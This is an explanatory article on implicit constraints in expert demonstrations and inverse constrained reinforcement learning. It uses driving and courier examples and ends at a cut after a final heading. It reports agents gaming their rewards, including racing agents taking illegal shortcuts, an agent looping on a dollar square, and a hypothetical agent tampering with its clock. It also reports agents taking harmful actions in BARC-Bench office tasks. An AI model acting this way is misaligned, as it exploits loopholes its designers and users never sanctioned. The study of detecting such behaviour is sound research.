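# Implicit constraints in expert behaviour, and whether beating the expert's return signals their violation

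## What limits do experts keep to that the reward leaves out?

Implicit constraints are limits that a skilled person keeps to while doing a task, although neither the instructions nor the measure of success includes them. For example, a motorist in a hurry still leaves extra room behind a lorry, and an office manager who books a meeting about a colleague's resignation keeps the word "resignation" off the shared calendar. Such limits also matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program can outscore the person whose work it learned from, and it may have done so through greater skill or by crossing a limit that the person respected. One family of training methods is based on the assumption that it crossed a limit.

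### Reward, return and policy

At each step, the program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It is trained to maximize its return, which is the total reward over a run. Most formulations discount the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for more the earlier it comes. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Because most tasks involve chance, the return of a policy means the average over the runs it would produce.

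A designer who wants a car to reach its exit quickly might set the reward at −1 for every second on the road. Without discounting, a 300-second trip has a return of −300, and a 280-second trip has a return of −280, which is higher and therefore better.

A demonstration is a recorded run of an expert doing the task. The expert return is what the expert's behaviour would earn under the reward the designer gave the agent, which the expert may never have seen. An expert need not be unusually talented. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues use the word for agents that abide by the constraints of their environment, which would include a careful commuter. Calling recorded drivers experts in this sense therefore assumes that they abide by the constraints, and not all real drivers do.

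### Writing a limit down

When a designer does know a limit, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a second number that counts breaches, and a budget for that cost. Apart from a term that favours randomness in the policy, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem like this:

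maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, ε is the budget, and E is the average over runs. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most ε.

Whether this limit is a hard or soft constraint depends on the budget ε. Suppose the car incurs a cost of one for every second it spends less than two seconds behind the vehicle in front. If ε is zero, the constraint is hard. The cost is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is always zero, which rules out any policy that ever follows this closely. An ε of five makes the constraint soft, because the car may then follow too closely for an average of five seconds a trip. Again ignoring discounting, a policy that tailgates for fifty seconds on one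 trip in ten, and never otherwise, stays within the budget. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) don't use an averaged cost and instead require the limit to hold at every step with probability 1.

One run of tailgating is enough to show that a policy breaks the hard version of the constraint, but only an average over many runs can show that it exceeds a soft budget. Outside reinforcement learning, "hard" and "soft" often have looser meanings. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), the requirements of clinical practice may be hard constraints on a care plan, and the advice in an optional handbook a soft one, with no averaging involved.

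All of this assumes that somebody has written the cost down. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is often easy to turn into a number, but the prohibitions are harder. An implicit constraint is a prohibition that appears in neither the reward nor the stated rules of the task.

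### Driving on a highway

Highway driving is the field's favourite example, and it is a good one because almost every reader has done it but almost nobody could write down the rules they follow. Anwar and colleagues imagine a designer who rewards a car for keeping its travel time short. "Get there quickly" would be a good instruction for a human driver, who would try to save time while still obeying traffic rules and not endangering passers-by. People rely on shared common sense when they talk to one another, and a learning agent lacks it unless somebody supplies it.

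The limits drivers set for themselves mostly concern their speed and the gap they leave to other cars. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe drivers as choosing an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. The right gap therefore depends on the conditions. The later survey gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The driver can merge into a fairly small gap when the weather is good and traffic is dense and slow, but the same gap would be reckless in bad weather with sparse, fast traffic. Baert and colleagues add that people slow down in heavy traffic and keep farther back behind a truck.

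A reward of minus one per second has no term for these limits. Saving a second by choosing a freer lane adds as much to the return as saving one by driving closer to the car ahead.

The exact constraints that human drivers satisfy are unknown, so a researcher who infers a constraint from recordings of real traffic has no known answer to check it against. Liu, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own constraints to simulated environments and training artificial experts to respect them. Inferred constraints can then be compared with the true ones, but the constraints the researchers chose may be simpler than the implicit ones people follow.

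### Where the limits come from

Drivers' unwritten limits have several origins, and the origin makes a difference to how much anyone should mind when an agent ignores one.

Some of these limits are social norms, such as the well-developed etiquette of motor racing. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, had to deal with this etiquette when they trained GT Sophy, an agent that races against champion players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Parts of it can be stated as precise rules. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) gives two: a driver defending a position may make only one sideways move to block an attacker, and must leave enough space when the attacker tries to pass along the edge of the track. The rest depends on judgement. Drivers tolerate a small accidental bump, and human stewards decide after an incident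 who, if anyone, deserves a penalty, considering factors such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards.

Safety margins protect against events that rarely happen. For example, a driver who halves the extra room they leave behind a truck will arrive a little sooner on nearly every trip and come to no harm. If the reward is for speed, this raises the average return unless the reward also includes a large enough penalty for crashing.

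Legal limits are written down, but they count as implicit here whenever the reward and the stated rules of the task omit them. People do not always obey them. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 44% of cars exceeded the 70 mph limit on motorways and 43% exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, compared with only 9% on single carriageways under the national speed limit. The department defines traffic as free-flowing where no junction, hill, sharp bend or speed camera restrains the driver. The motorway drivers who exceed the legal limit keep, at best, to a higher customary one. Recordings of their driving would contain that customary limit, so an agent that learned from them could match its experts exactly and still break the law.

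The last, more awkward kind of limit is physical, such as the time people need to react. These limits shape expert behaviour without anybody having chosen them. Wurman and colleagues note that a human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. The agent has learned more precisely when to brake, and its brakes are no stronger than the human's. It acts ten times a second, which Wurman and colleagues claim is no particular advantage over professional gamers or athletes. No rule of racing requires early braking, and an agent that brakes later wrongs nobody, even though braking early looks like a limit the human keeps to.

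An agent with faster reflexes than a human may still have to allow for human reaction times when it is following a human driver. When GT Sophy practised only against copies of itself, it was unprepared for opponents who braked early, and an agent that doesn't expect this runs into the car in front and is penalised. Part of the gap between cars on a highway allows for slow human reflexes, and a machine with faster ones might safely leave less space. But part of it is for the benefit of the other people on the road, who still have human reflexes and may reasonably object to a car following two metres behind them.

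### Why nobody states them

The simplest reason a reward leaves out limits that experts keep to is that there are too many to list. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a test of how software agents handle everyday requests, starts from the observation that speakers leave constraints out because they expect listeners to infer them. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean documents from current projects or files that have no backup. It would be easy to add more exceptions, and listing them all could take as much work as doing the deleting.

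Many of the limits are also hard to list because they change with the situation. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that constraints are hard to specify when they vary over time, depend on context and are part of the expert's own experience. The GT Sophy team, for example, tried several ways of turning racing etiquette into automatic penalties based on an analysis of each collision. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, regardless of fault, and added a further penalty for collisions that were probably unacceptable. This rule is stricter and much cruder than the norm human drivers follow, but a program could compute it.

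People tend not to notice a limit until someone crosses it. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the obvious numerical proxy for good sportsmanship was the time a car spends in contact with other cars. The researchers also had to count time off the course, because some of their agents had gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

Office work has the same gaps. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 tasks in which a harmless request leaves room for a harmful action, including the calendar entry about a departing colleague. It sorts the boundaries by where an agent could find them: stated outright in a message or document, implied by conflicting records, or based on ordinary social expectations. Four current AI models attempted every task five times. The share of tasks on which all five attempts were safe ranged from 9.1% for the weakest model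 to 72.7% for the strongest. The researchers began from tasks that another model had already failed in two runs out of three, so these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They do show that a request can look complete to a reasonable person and still leave out something the agent needed to be told.

### The lion on the lower bridge

If nobody states the limits, one could try to infer them from what experts do. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon in which an agent starts on one side of a small map and earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal on the other side. There are two bridges, and the lower one makes the trip shorter. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, and the expert, who knows this, takes the upper one. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so an agent that simply maximises its reward learns to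 take the lower bridge. It does better than the expert in simulation, but in the real world the lion eats it.

Strictly speaking, the lion is not one of the kinds of limit above. It is a fact about the world that the simulator lacks, but in practice the methods treat missing facts and missing norms alike. The cartoon is also easier to interpret than most real cases, because the reader can see the lion. An agent that had only the expert's route would see a detour that takes extra time, without knowing the reason for it. Anwar and colleagues argue that the agent could still have concluded from the detour that the lower bridge should be avoided for some unknown reason.

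If a behaviour would earn a high reward but never appears in the expert's runs, Baert and colleagues call it a "potential" constraint, because some principle probably keeps the expert from it. The stronger claim, without "potential" or "probably", is that an expert earns the highest return possible without breaking any constraint, stated or implicit. It would follow that an agent with excess return, meaning a return above the expert's under the same reward, must have broken at least one of them.

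## Why would a return above the expert's mean that a constraint was broken?

A courier drives a parcel 20 km along a road at exactly the 50 km/h speed limit and arrives after 24 minutes. An agent that receives a reward of −1 per second makes the same trip in 18 minutes. Without discounting, the agent's return is −1,080 and the courier's is −1,440, so the agent's excess return is 360. Covering 20 km in 18 minutes takes an average speed of 66.7 km/h, so the agent must have broken the limit.

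An observer who knew nothing about speed limits could still conclude that the agent had broken some rule, provided the courier did as well as the rules allow.

### The proof

Write F for the set of feasible policies, meaning those that satisfy every constraint, stated or implicit. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and π_E for the expert's policy. The argument assumes that no feasible policy does better than the expert's:

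J(π_E) ≥ J(π)  for every π in F

If a policy π′ has J(π′) > J(π_E), it can't be in F, because the assumption gives J(π_E) ≥ J(π) for every policy π in F. So π′ breaks at least one constraint. If it satisfies all the stated constraints, any constraint it breaks must be implicit.

The proof holds for any reward and any kind of constraint. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, call a version of it the "key insight" behind their method. Their version applies to single runs. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, every better run must be unsafe. They count a run as better only if it also obeys the known constraints, such as the physics of the vehicle and the required start and finish. Without that condition, leaving a parcel at the depot would count as better than delivering it, because it takes less time.

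A return must be strictly higher than the expert's to show that a constraint was broken. A policy can take a different path and equal the expert's return without breaking any. If a second 20 km road with the same limit ran along the other bank of a river, a driver could take it in the same 24 minutes and break no rule. When Yue, Li and Liu (2024) introduce the idea informally in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, they claim that such a policy must have broken a constraint, but their formal result doesn't treat an action as a violation if it only does as well as the expert's.

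### One action at a time

The proof applies to a whole policy, but it is often more useful to know which of the agent's actions was the problem. Yue, Li and Liu prove a version for single actions, and Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it with a short explanation. It uses the notion of advantage, which measures how much better or worse one action is than the expert's usual behaviour. Let Qʳ(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy from then on, and let Vʳ(s) be the expected return from following the expert's policy all along. The reward advantage of the action is the difference:

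Aʳ(s, a) = Qʳ(s, a) − Vʳ(s)

Suppose the courier chooses a speed at every kilometre marker. The next kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 54 seconds at 66.7 km/h, so driving one fast kilometre and then continuing as usual has an advantage of 18. The agent does this twenty times, so its excess return is 20 × 18 = 360. In general, an agent's excess return equals the expected sum of the advantages of the actions it takes, discounted if the return is. An agent that outscores the expert must therefore take some action with a positive advantage.

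The hidden cost has the same two quantities. Qᶜ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a and then following the expert, and Vᶜ(s) is the expected total cost of following the expert throughout. The lemma divides actions into three groups:

- If the expert sometimes takes a in s, then Qᶜ(s, a) = Vᶜ(s).
- If the expert never takes a in s, and Aʳ(s, a) > 0, then Qᶜ(s, a) > Vᶜ(s).
- If the expert never takes a in s, and Aʳ(s, a) ≤ 0, then Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ Vᶜ(s).

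The middle line applies the proof to a single action. At every marker the courier could have saved 18 seconds by driving faster, but never did. If driving faster had added no hidden cost, the courier could have earned more that way while still satisfying every constraint, and so would not have been optimal.

In a small example from the 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid two squares wide and five long to reach a reward of 10, with a discount factor of 0.7. One square on the direct path is forbidden, so the expert walks around it. Where the paths separate, the direct path needs three more moves and is worth 4.9, while the detour needs five and is worth about 2.4. Stepping onto the forbidden square therefore has an advantage of about 2.5, and since the expert doesn't take that step, it has a hidden cost by the lemma.

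The action itself may not break a constraint, because Qᶜ includes every later cost. Suppose the agent turns into a side street whose only way out is past a no-entry sign. The turn is legal, but it commits the agent to a violation. If the street saves time, the lemma will assign a hidden cost to the turn.

### What the argument takes for granted

Suppose there is also a 14 km road to the same address, with the same 50 km/h limit, and the courier doesn't know about it. An agent that drives this road at the limit arrives after 16.8 minutes. Its return is −1,008, which is 432 above the courier's, and it has broken no rule. Its excess return is larger than the speeding agent's, so an observer who judged by returns alone would be more suspicious of it. The speeding agent's time of 18 minutes is also ambiguous, because an agent could match it legally by driving the shorter road at 46.7 km/h.

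The logic of the proof is still fine, but it no longer applies, because one of its premises is false. There are five in all:

- The expert earns the highest return that any feasible policy can earn.
- The reward used in the comparison is the one the expert was pursuing.
- The agent and the expert have the same actions, information and environment.
- The recorded returns are correct.
- The comparison is between expected returns and not between lucky runs.

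Papers in this field usually state some of these assumptions. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), for example, assumes that the reward is known, that it contains no penalty for breaking the hidden constraint, and that the demonstrations are feasible and close to optimal. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about the conclusion in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, writing that actions that a reward-maximising policy takes but the expert does not are "likely to be forbidden".

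**The expert is optimal.** This premise fails when the courier doesn't know about the shorter road. A program that relied on it would conclude from the courier's runs that the 14 km road was closed. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) states that its own method would probably make this kind of mistake with suboptimal demonstrations, by learning some other constraint under which they become optimal. Experts who fall short of optimal by a known amount are easier to deal with, and a later section covers them.

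Optimality is also hard to check. On the 20 km road, anyone who knows the speed limit can confirm that 24 minutes is the best lawful time. But when the constraint is hidden, nobody can tell which policies are feasible, so nobody can confirm that the expert's is the best of them. In practice, people infer optimality from the expert's skill or experience, which is weaker evidence than the proof requires.

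Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the expert is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to a demonstration would raise its return without breaking a constraint. They therefore look for violations among higher-return behaviours that are close to the demonstrations. This would help in the courier's case. Driving slightly faster on the 20 km road is a small change, and it is illegal. The 14 km road is a different route, so local optimality does not imply that taking it breaks a constraint.

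The proof still works if the expert breaks a constraint, as long as the expert earns at least as much as the best feasible policy. If the courier drove at 60 km/h and took 20 minutes, an agent that took 18 minutes would also have been speeding. An agent that took 22 minutes would have been speeding too, at an average of 54.5 km/h, but comparing its return with the courier's would not reveal it.

**The inference assumes that the expert was pursuing this reward.** Suppose the courier drives at 45 km/h to save fuel and takes 26 minutes and 40 seconds. An agent that drives at 50 km/h has excess return under a reward for speed, but only because it uses more fuel and the courier was optimising something else. Recordings of the courier's speed would look the same whether 45 km/h was a preference or a limit. Chou and colleagues therefore assume a known objective. If a constraint is represented as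 one more penalty in an unknown reward, it becomes unclear whether the expert made a particular movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task better.

**The agent and the expert face the same problem.** An agent with live traffic data can avoid a queue that the courier could not have known about. An agent whose van accelerates harder can leave every junction faster than the courier while staying under the speed limit. In both cases, the courier may have done as well as possible with the information and van they had.

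*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an inferred constraint can depend on the expert's vehicle. The researchers simulated an agile car and one with less than half as much control over its speed and turning, each steering around a circular obstacle. They then inferred a no-go region from each car's demonstrations. The region was larger for the less agile car, because a car that turns slowly can be certain to crash while it is still some way from the obstacle. An agile agent could pass safely through part of the larger region, perhaps with a better time than the expert, so it would be needlessly cautious if it treated the whole region as forbidden.

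An excess return can also be a useful warning when the agent and the expert act in different environments. The agent in the lion cartoon violates no constraint in its simulator by taking the lower bridge, but the expert was acting in the real world, where the agent will eventually have to cross.

**The inference assumes that the returns are correct.** If the agent's clock loses 15 seconds every minute, it will record a lawful 24-minute trip as 18 minutes, and the excess return will be a measurement error. If the agent itself had slowed the clock, it would still have obeyed the speed limit, but it would have broken a different constraint, since presumably nobody wants it to falsify its delivery times.

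**The returns are averages.** Suppose the road has ten traffic lights, each independently red half the time, and each red light adds a minute. A lawful trip now takes 29 minutes on average, but a driver who meets only one red light arrives in 25, beating the courier's average by four minutes without breaking any rule. The chance of meeting at most one red light is about 1%, but someone who runs a lawful agent a hundred times and reports its best time has about a two-in-three chance of reporting a time at least this good.

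### When the limit is itself an average

So far the speed limit has been a hard constraint. Suppose instead that it is soft, and drivers may average up to 1.8 minutes per trip above 50 km/h. Suppose also that the van's top speed is 66.7 km/h, and that there are no traffic lights and no shorter road. Each minute at top speed saves a third of a minute compared with driving at 50 km/h, so the best feasible policy saves an average of 0.6 minutes per trip, which brings the average trip to 23.4 minutes. The courier could achieve this by driving the first 2 km of every trip at top speed, or by driving the whole way at top speed on one trip in ten.

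If the courier makes one fast trip in ten, an agent that produces an 18-minute run might be following the courier's policy, so one such run doesn't prove a violation. An average below 23.4 minutes would prove that the agent had exceeded the budget.

Yue and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that under a soft constraint, a feasible policy may take any action in any state, because discounting can make the cost of a sufficiently late violation as small as necessary. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* suggests that it may be better to require the total cost to stay within its limit with at least a given probability. That would restrict how often bad trips happen but would still allow a single bad trip.

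The single-action lemma therefore needs the extra assumption that either the constraint is hard, or it is soft and the expert's policy is deterministic, which means that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. For example, the courier who speeds on one trip in ten sometimes drives fast and sometimes drives at the limit, so by the first line of the lemma both actions should have the same expected cost. But a fast trip has a cost of 18 minutes of speeding, and a normal trip has a cost of zero. The courier who always speeds for the first 2 km doesn't cause this problem.

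Yue and colleagues also prove in the 2024 paper that if the expert never takes some action with a positive reward advantage, the expert must have used up the whole budget. Otherwise, the expert could take that action with a small probability, stay within the budget and get a higher return. The courier's refusal to speed after the first 2 km is therefore evidence that the courier had no budget left for speeding.

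### Why a low return doesn't prove compliance

The converse of the rule is false, because an agent can break a constraint and still earn no more than the expert. Suppose an agent drives the first 10 km at 80 km/h and the next 10 km at 30 km/h. It takes 27.5 minutes, longer than the courier, even though it drives well above the limit for 7.5 minutes. Breaking a constraint creates an opportunity to earn more, but an agent can waste that opportunity or do the rest of the task so badly that its return is low anyway.

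Some violations bring no gain. If driving on the pavement is slower than driving on the road, the courier has no reason to do it even if it is legal, so the courier's behaviour gives no evidence of whether a rule forbids it. An agent that drove on the pavement would lose time, and its low return would not indicate that it had endangered anybody.

The third line of the lemma assigns no extra cost to actions that earn no more than the expert's, but this is not evidence that those actions are safe. In the proof, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the expert would be optimal whatever these actions cost. They assign no extra cost because they are looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour, which is a reasonable convention when the aim is to avoid unnecessary prohibitions.

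### Which constraint was it?

Even when all the premises hold, the proof shows only that the agent broke at least one constraint. In the original example, the speed limit was easy to identify as the broken constraint because the length of the road was given. An observer who knew only the two arrival times could equally suspect that the agent had used a bus lane, driven the wrong way down a one-way street, or broken several constraints at once.

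The same ambiguity appears in the mathematics. Chou and colleagues divide the space of possible situations into cells and label each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The labels of the cells that a demonstration passes through must add up to 0. If a run beats the demonstration, its labels must add up to at least 1, and any of its cells that no demonstration has visited could be unsafe. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) describe the problem similarly. They assume that a run with a higher return than the expert's contains a violation, but its individual states have no labels, and many of them may be acceptable.

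Liu and colleagues note in their survey that more than one constraint can explain the same demonstrations equally well, and that the usual remedy is to prefer the smallest one. Kim and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, so we can't choose between them from the expert's behaviour.

Qadri and colleagues prove that one ambiguity remains however many safe demonstrations there are. An expert who avoids every state in which a crash has happened has the same best policy as one who also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, because nobody can enter the second kind of state and still avoid the first. So nobody can tell from the demonstrations whether the underlying rule is "do not hit the tree" or "do not be three metres from the tree at this speed". The two rules are equivalent for the driver who provided the demonstrations,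 but an agent with better brakes could violate the second without violating the first.

Kim and colleagues also work out what it would take to exactly identify a constraint that assigns a cost to each state-action pair. Their result requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning more. A seven-by-seven grid with four possible moves would require 196 experts. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim instead for a policy that is about as safe as the expert's and earns at least as much.

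## How do algorithms use this rule to recover hidden constraints?

Demonstrations contain only behaviour that the expert considered acceptable, so they include no examples of what to avoid. A program that has the reward function can use the rule to produce such examples by searching for runs that score higher than the expert's. If the premises hold, every run it finds breaks a hidden constraint. The search can be done in a simulator, so it doesn't cause real crashes. The earliest method treats every higher-scoring run as certainly unsafe, while later methods treat it as weaker evidence.

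### Searching for better runs

The method that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 takes as input the reward, how the vehicle moves, what its controls can do, and where each run must start and finish. As before, a run counts as better only if it also obeys these known constraints. In many of their experiments the reward favours short paths, so a better run is a shorter one.

Finding better runs is the hardest part, because each one is a solution to a planning problem. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for every coordinate at every time step. The program starts at a point in the set of better runs, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the set.

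Most samples give little information on their own. Suppose a map has 25 squares, and a run that beats the expert's return passes through seven of them, of which the first and last are already known to be safe. At least one of the other five must be unsafe, which rules out only the 1 in 32 possible maps on which all five are safe. The program learns much more if it copies the expert's demonstration and changes a single square. If the altered run beats the expert's return, the new square must be unsafe, because the expert visited all the others. This rules out the half of the possible maps on which that square is safe.

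The algorithm then solves an integer program, which means it searches for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. The numbers are the labels from the previous section. Every square on a demonstration must be labelled 0, and every better run must include at least one square labelled 1. Usually many sets of labels fit. To find the squares that are certainly unsafe, the algorithm takes one square at a time, labels it safe, and checks whether any set of labels still fits. If none does, that square must be unsafe.

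Chou and colleagues tested how much the better runs contribute on a five-by-five grid. An agent sought the shortest path and could move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, but a U-shaped group of squares was forbidden. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ maps (about 34 million) were possible. The table gives the number still possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
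| Using the demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using better runs as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert has left eight squares unvisited. Each could be safe or unsafe, so 256 maps remain possible. The better runs prove that six of these squares are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is too, which leaves three possible maps. More demonstrations would not help, because no choice of start and goal produces a better run that passes through only one of those two squares.

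### Only the edge is certain

On larger maps, much of the unsafe region stays uncertain in this way. Chou and colleagues prove that if an agent can move at most a distance Δx in one step, every state that their method can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the region's edge. To prove a state unsafe, the program needs a better run on which every other state is known to be safe. The states just before and after it are therefore safe and at most Δx away. As the time steps get shorter, the strip of provably unsafe states narrows until only the boundary is left.

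Suppose an expert always walks around a lake. A program can prove that the water's edge is forbidden, because cutting the corner through the shallows would be shorter. It can't prove anything about the middle, where there might be a dry island, because every route there already crosses water. This doesn't affect another walker, who can't reach the middle without crossing the edge either. But a machine that covers more ground in one step could follow the same constraints, pass over the edge, and land in the middle without the program having established whether that is allowed.

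The program may not even find an obstacle's whole edge. Where the expert walks in a straight line, no path is shorter, so that part of the demonstration gives no evidence about anything beside it. Long straight sides are also hard to detect, because no shorter path enters the obstacle for just one step. A reward for short paths therefore provides more evidence about corners than about straight sides.

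One remedy is to add an assumption about what unsafe regions usually look like. When Chou and colleagues set the program to favour maps on which neighbouring squares have the same label, it recovered a U-shaped region without error. But the result is now a best guess, with no guarantee that every square marked unsafe is unsafe. In a test with a simulated car, which can't turn on the spot, the method wrongly marked as forbidden some safe ground that no demonstration had crossed.

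A good description of the constraint can help more than extra data. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The researchers told the program that slope was the relevant quantity, and it recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. What it learned about one hillside applied to all others of the same steepness, whereas a program using map positions would have had to learn about each hillside separately. But somebody has to know what kind of limit the expert keeps to, and for an implicit constraint, finding that out may be most of the problem.

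### From possible constraints to likely ones

When several maps fit the evidence, the integer program has no reason to prefer one of them unless a researcher supplies it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that an expert chooses among permitted runs at random but favours those with high returns:

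P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)  if the run ξ obeys the constraints C, and 0 otherwise

R(ξ) is the return of the run. Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all runs that obey C, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the expert picks the best option. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random among the runs that obey C, and as β grows its choices approach optimal.

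A constraint doesn't change the returns of the demonstrations, so it can make them more probable only by removing other runs from Z(C). The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything the expert did. Runs with high returns are the most probable, so forbidding them raises the probability of the demonstrations the most.

For example, suppose a courier can choose between routes that take 20, 22 and 25 minutes, with a reward of −1 per minute and β = 1. The courier takes the 22-minute route every day for ten days. If no constraint applies, the formula gives this route a probability of 0.12 each day, and the chance of seeing it ten times in a row is about one in two billion. If a rule closes the 20-minute route, the daily probability rises to 0.95 and the chance of ten in a row to 0.62. If a rule closes the 25-minute route instead, the probabilities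 are almost the same as with no constraint.

Under the strict rule, one day would have been enough to conclude that the fastest route was closed. Here, one day makes that explanation only about eight times as probable as no constraint, and the evidence builds up each day the courier doesn't take the faster route. This suits real people better, since they sometimes take the second-best road for no reason. It doesn't help with a courier who has never heard of the 20-minute route. That courier will never take it, so the method will rate a ban on it as more and more probable.

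Closing both of the other routes would raise the probability of the courier's behaviour to 1. If the method kept adding constraints in this way, it would forbid everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one hardly improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and in their main tests they stop when a constraint reduces it by no more than 0.1. In the courier's case, closing the 20-minute route reduces the divergence by 2.08, and then closing the 25-minute route reduces it by only 0.05, so the program would close only the 20-minute route.

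Adding constraints one at a time also means the program doesn't have to compare every possible combination. The result may not be the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would. For longer lists, the figure is always at least about 63%.

They tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It recovered most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly any agent would have made that move anyway, and its absence from the demonstrations was no surprise. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They derived the reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of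 the floor, but it also wrongly marked three other spots as forbidden.

### Letting a policy look for the loopholes

Both of these methods depend on listing states or squares, which becomes impossible for complicated machines. A simulated robot with 18 numbers to describe its state would need 10¹⁸ cells if each number had only ten divisions. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the list with a neural network, ζ, which takes a state and an action and gives a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the action is permitted. They train it in a loop:

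1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what ζ currently marks as forbidden.
2. Record some runs of this policy.
3. Adjust ζ upwards on the states and actions in the expert's demonstrations, and downwards on those in the policy's runs.
4. Go back to the first step.

The third step follows from the same likelihood formula. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, the direction of the adjustment is

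average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over the policy's runs of ∇ log ζ(τ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and ζ(τ) is the product of ζ over all the steps of a run τ. Where the policy and the expert behave alike, the two terms cancel. Where the policy has found a profitable shortcut that the expert never takes, only the second term applies, and ζ falls. The next policy has to look for its reward elsewhere. An extra term in the training discourages the network from forbidding more than it needs to.

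One of their tests is a small case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. The agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a square with a dollar sign. An agent that only maximises its reward moves back and forth onto the same dollar square and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track. After training with the learned constraint, the agent matched the expert's performance.

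This success depended on the expert having a good reason to drive around the track. The program has no concept of cheating, so it would have learned the same constraint from an expert who had never thought of stepping back and forth. Anwar and colleagues knew the reason because they designed the task, so the premises of the rule held from the start. The test shows that the loop can find a constraint when there is one, but not how often there is one when an agent outscores an expert in practice.

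They also tested whether the program had learned a constraint or had only learned to copy the expert. A simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, learned to stay out of an area behind its starting point. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to a simple moving point with a different reward and to an Ant with two disabled legs, and both learned to perform as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods failed this test, although one of those methods had worked perfectly well on the original Ant. Under those constraints, the new robots committed no violations but earned less than robots that ignored constraints altogether, probably because the constraints ruled out far too much.

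The forbidden area in this test was a fixed part of the floor, which is the same for every robot. Many constraints also depend on the robot's body. One example is the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, which Qadri and colleagues showed a program may recover. If a researcher transferred such a constraint from one car to another with better brakes, it would be wrong for the second car because it would assume the first car's longer braking distance.

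### When a better run is only a suspect

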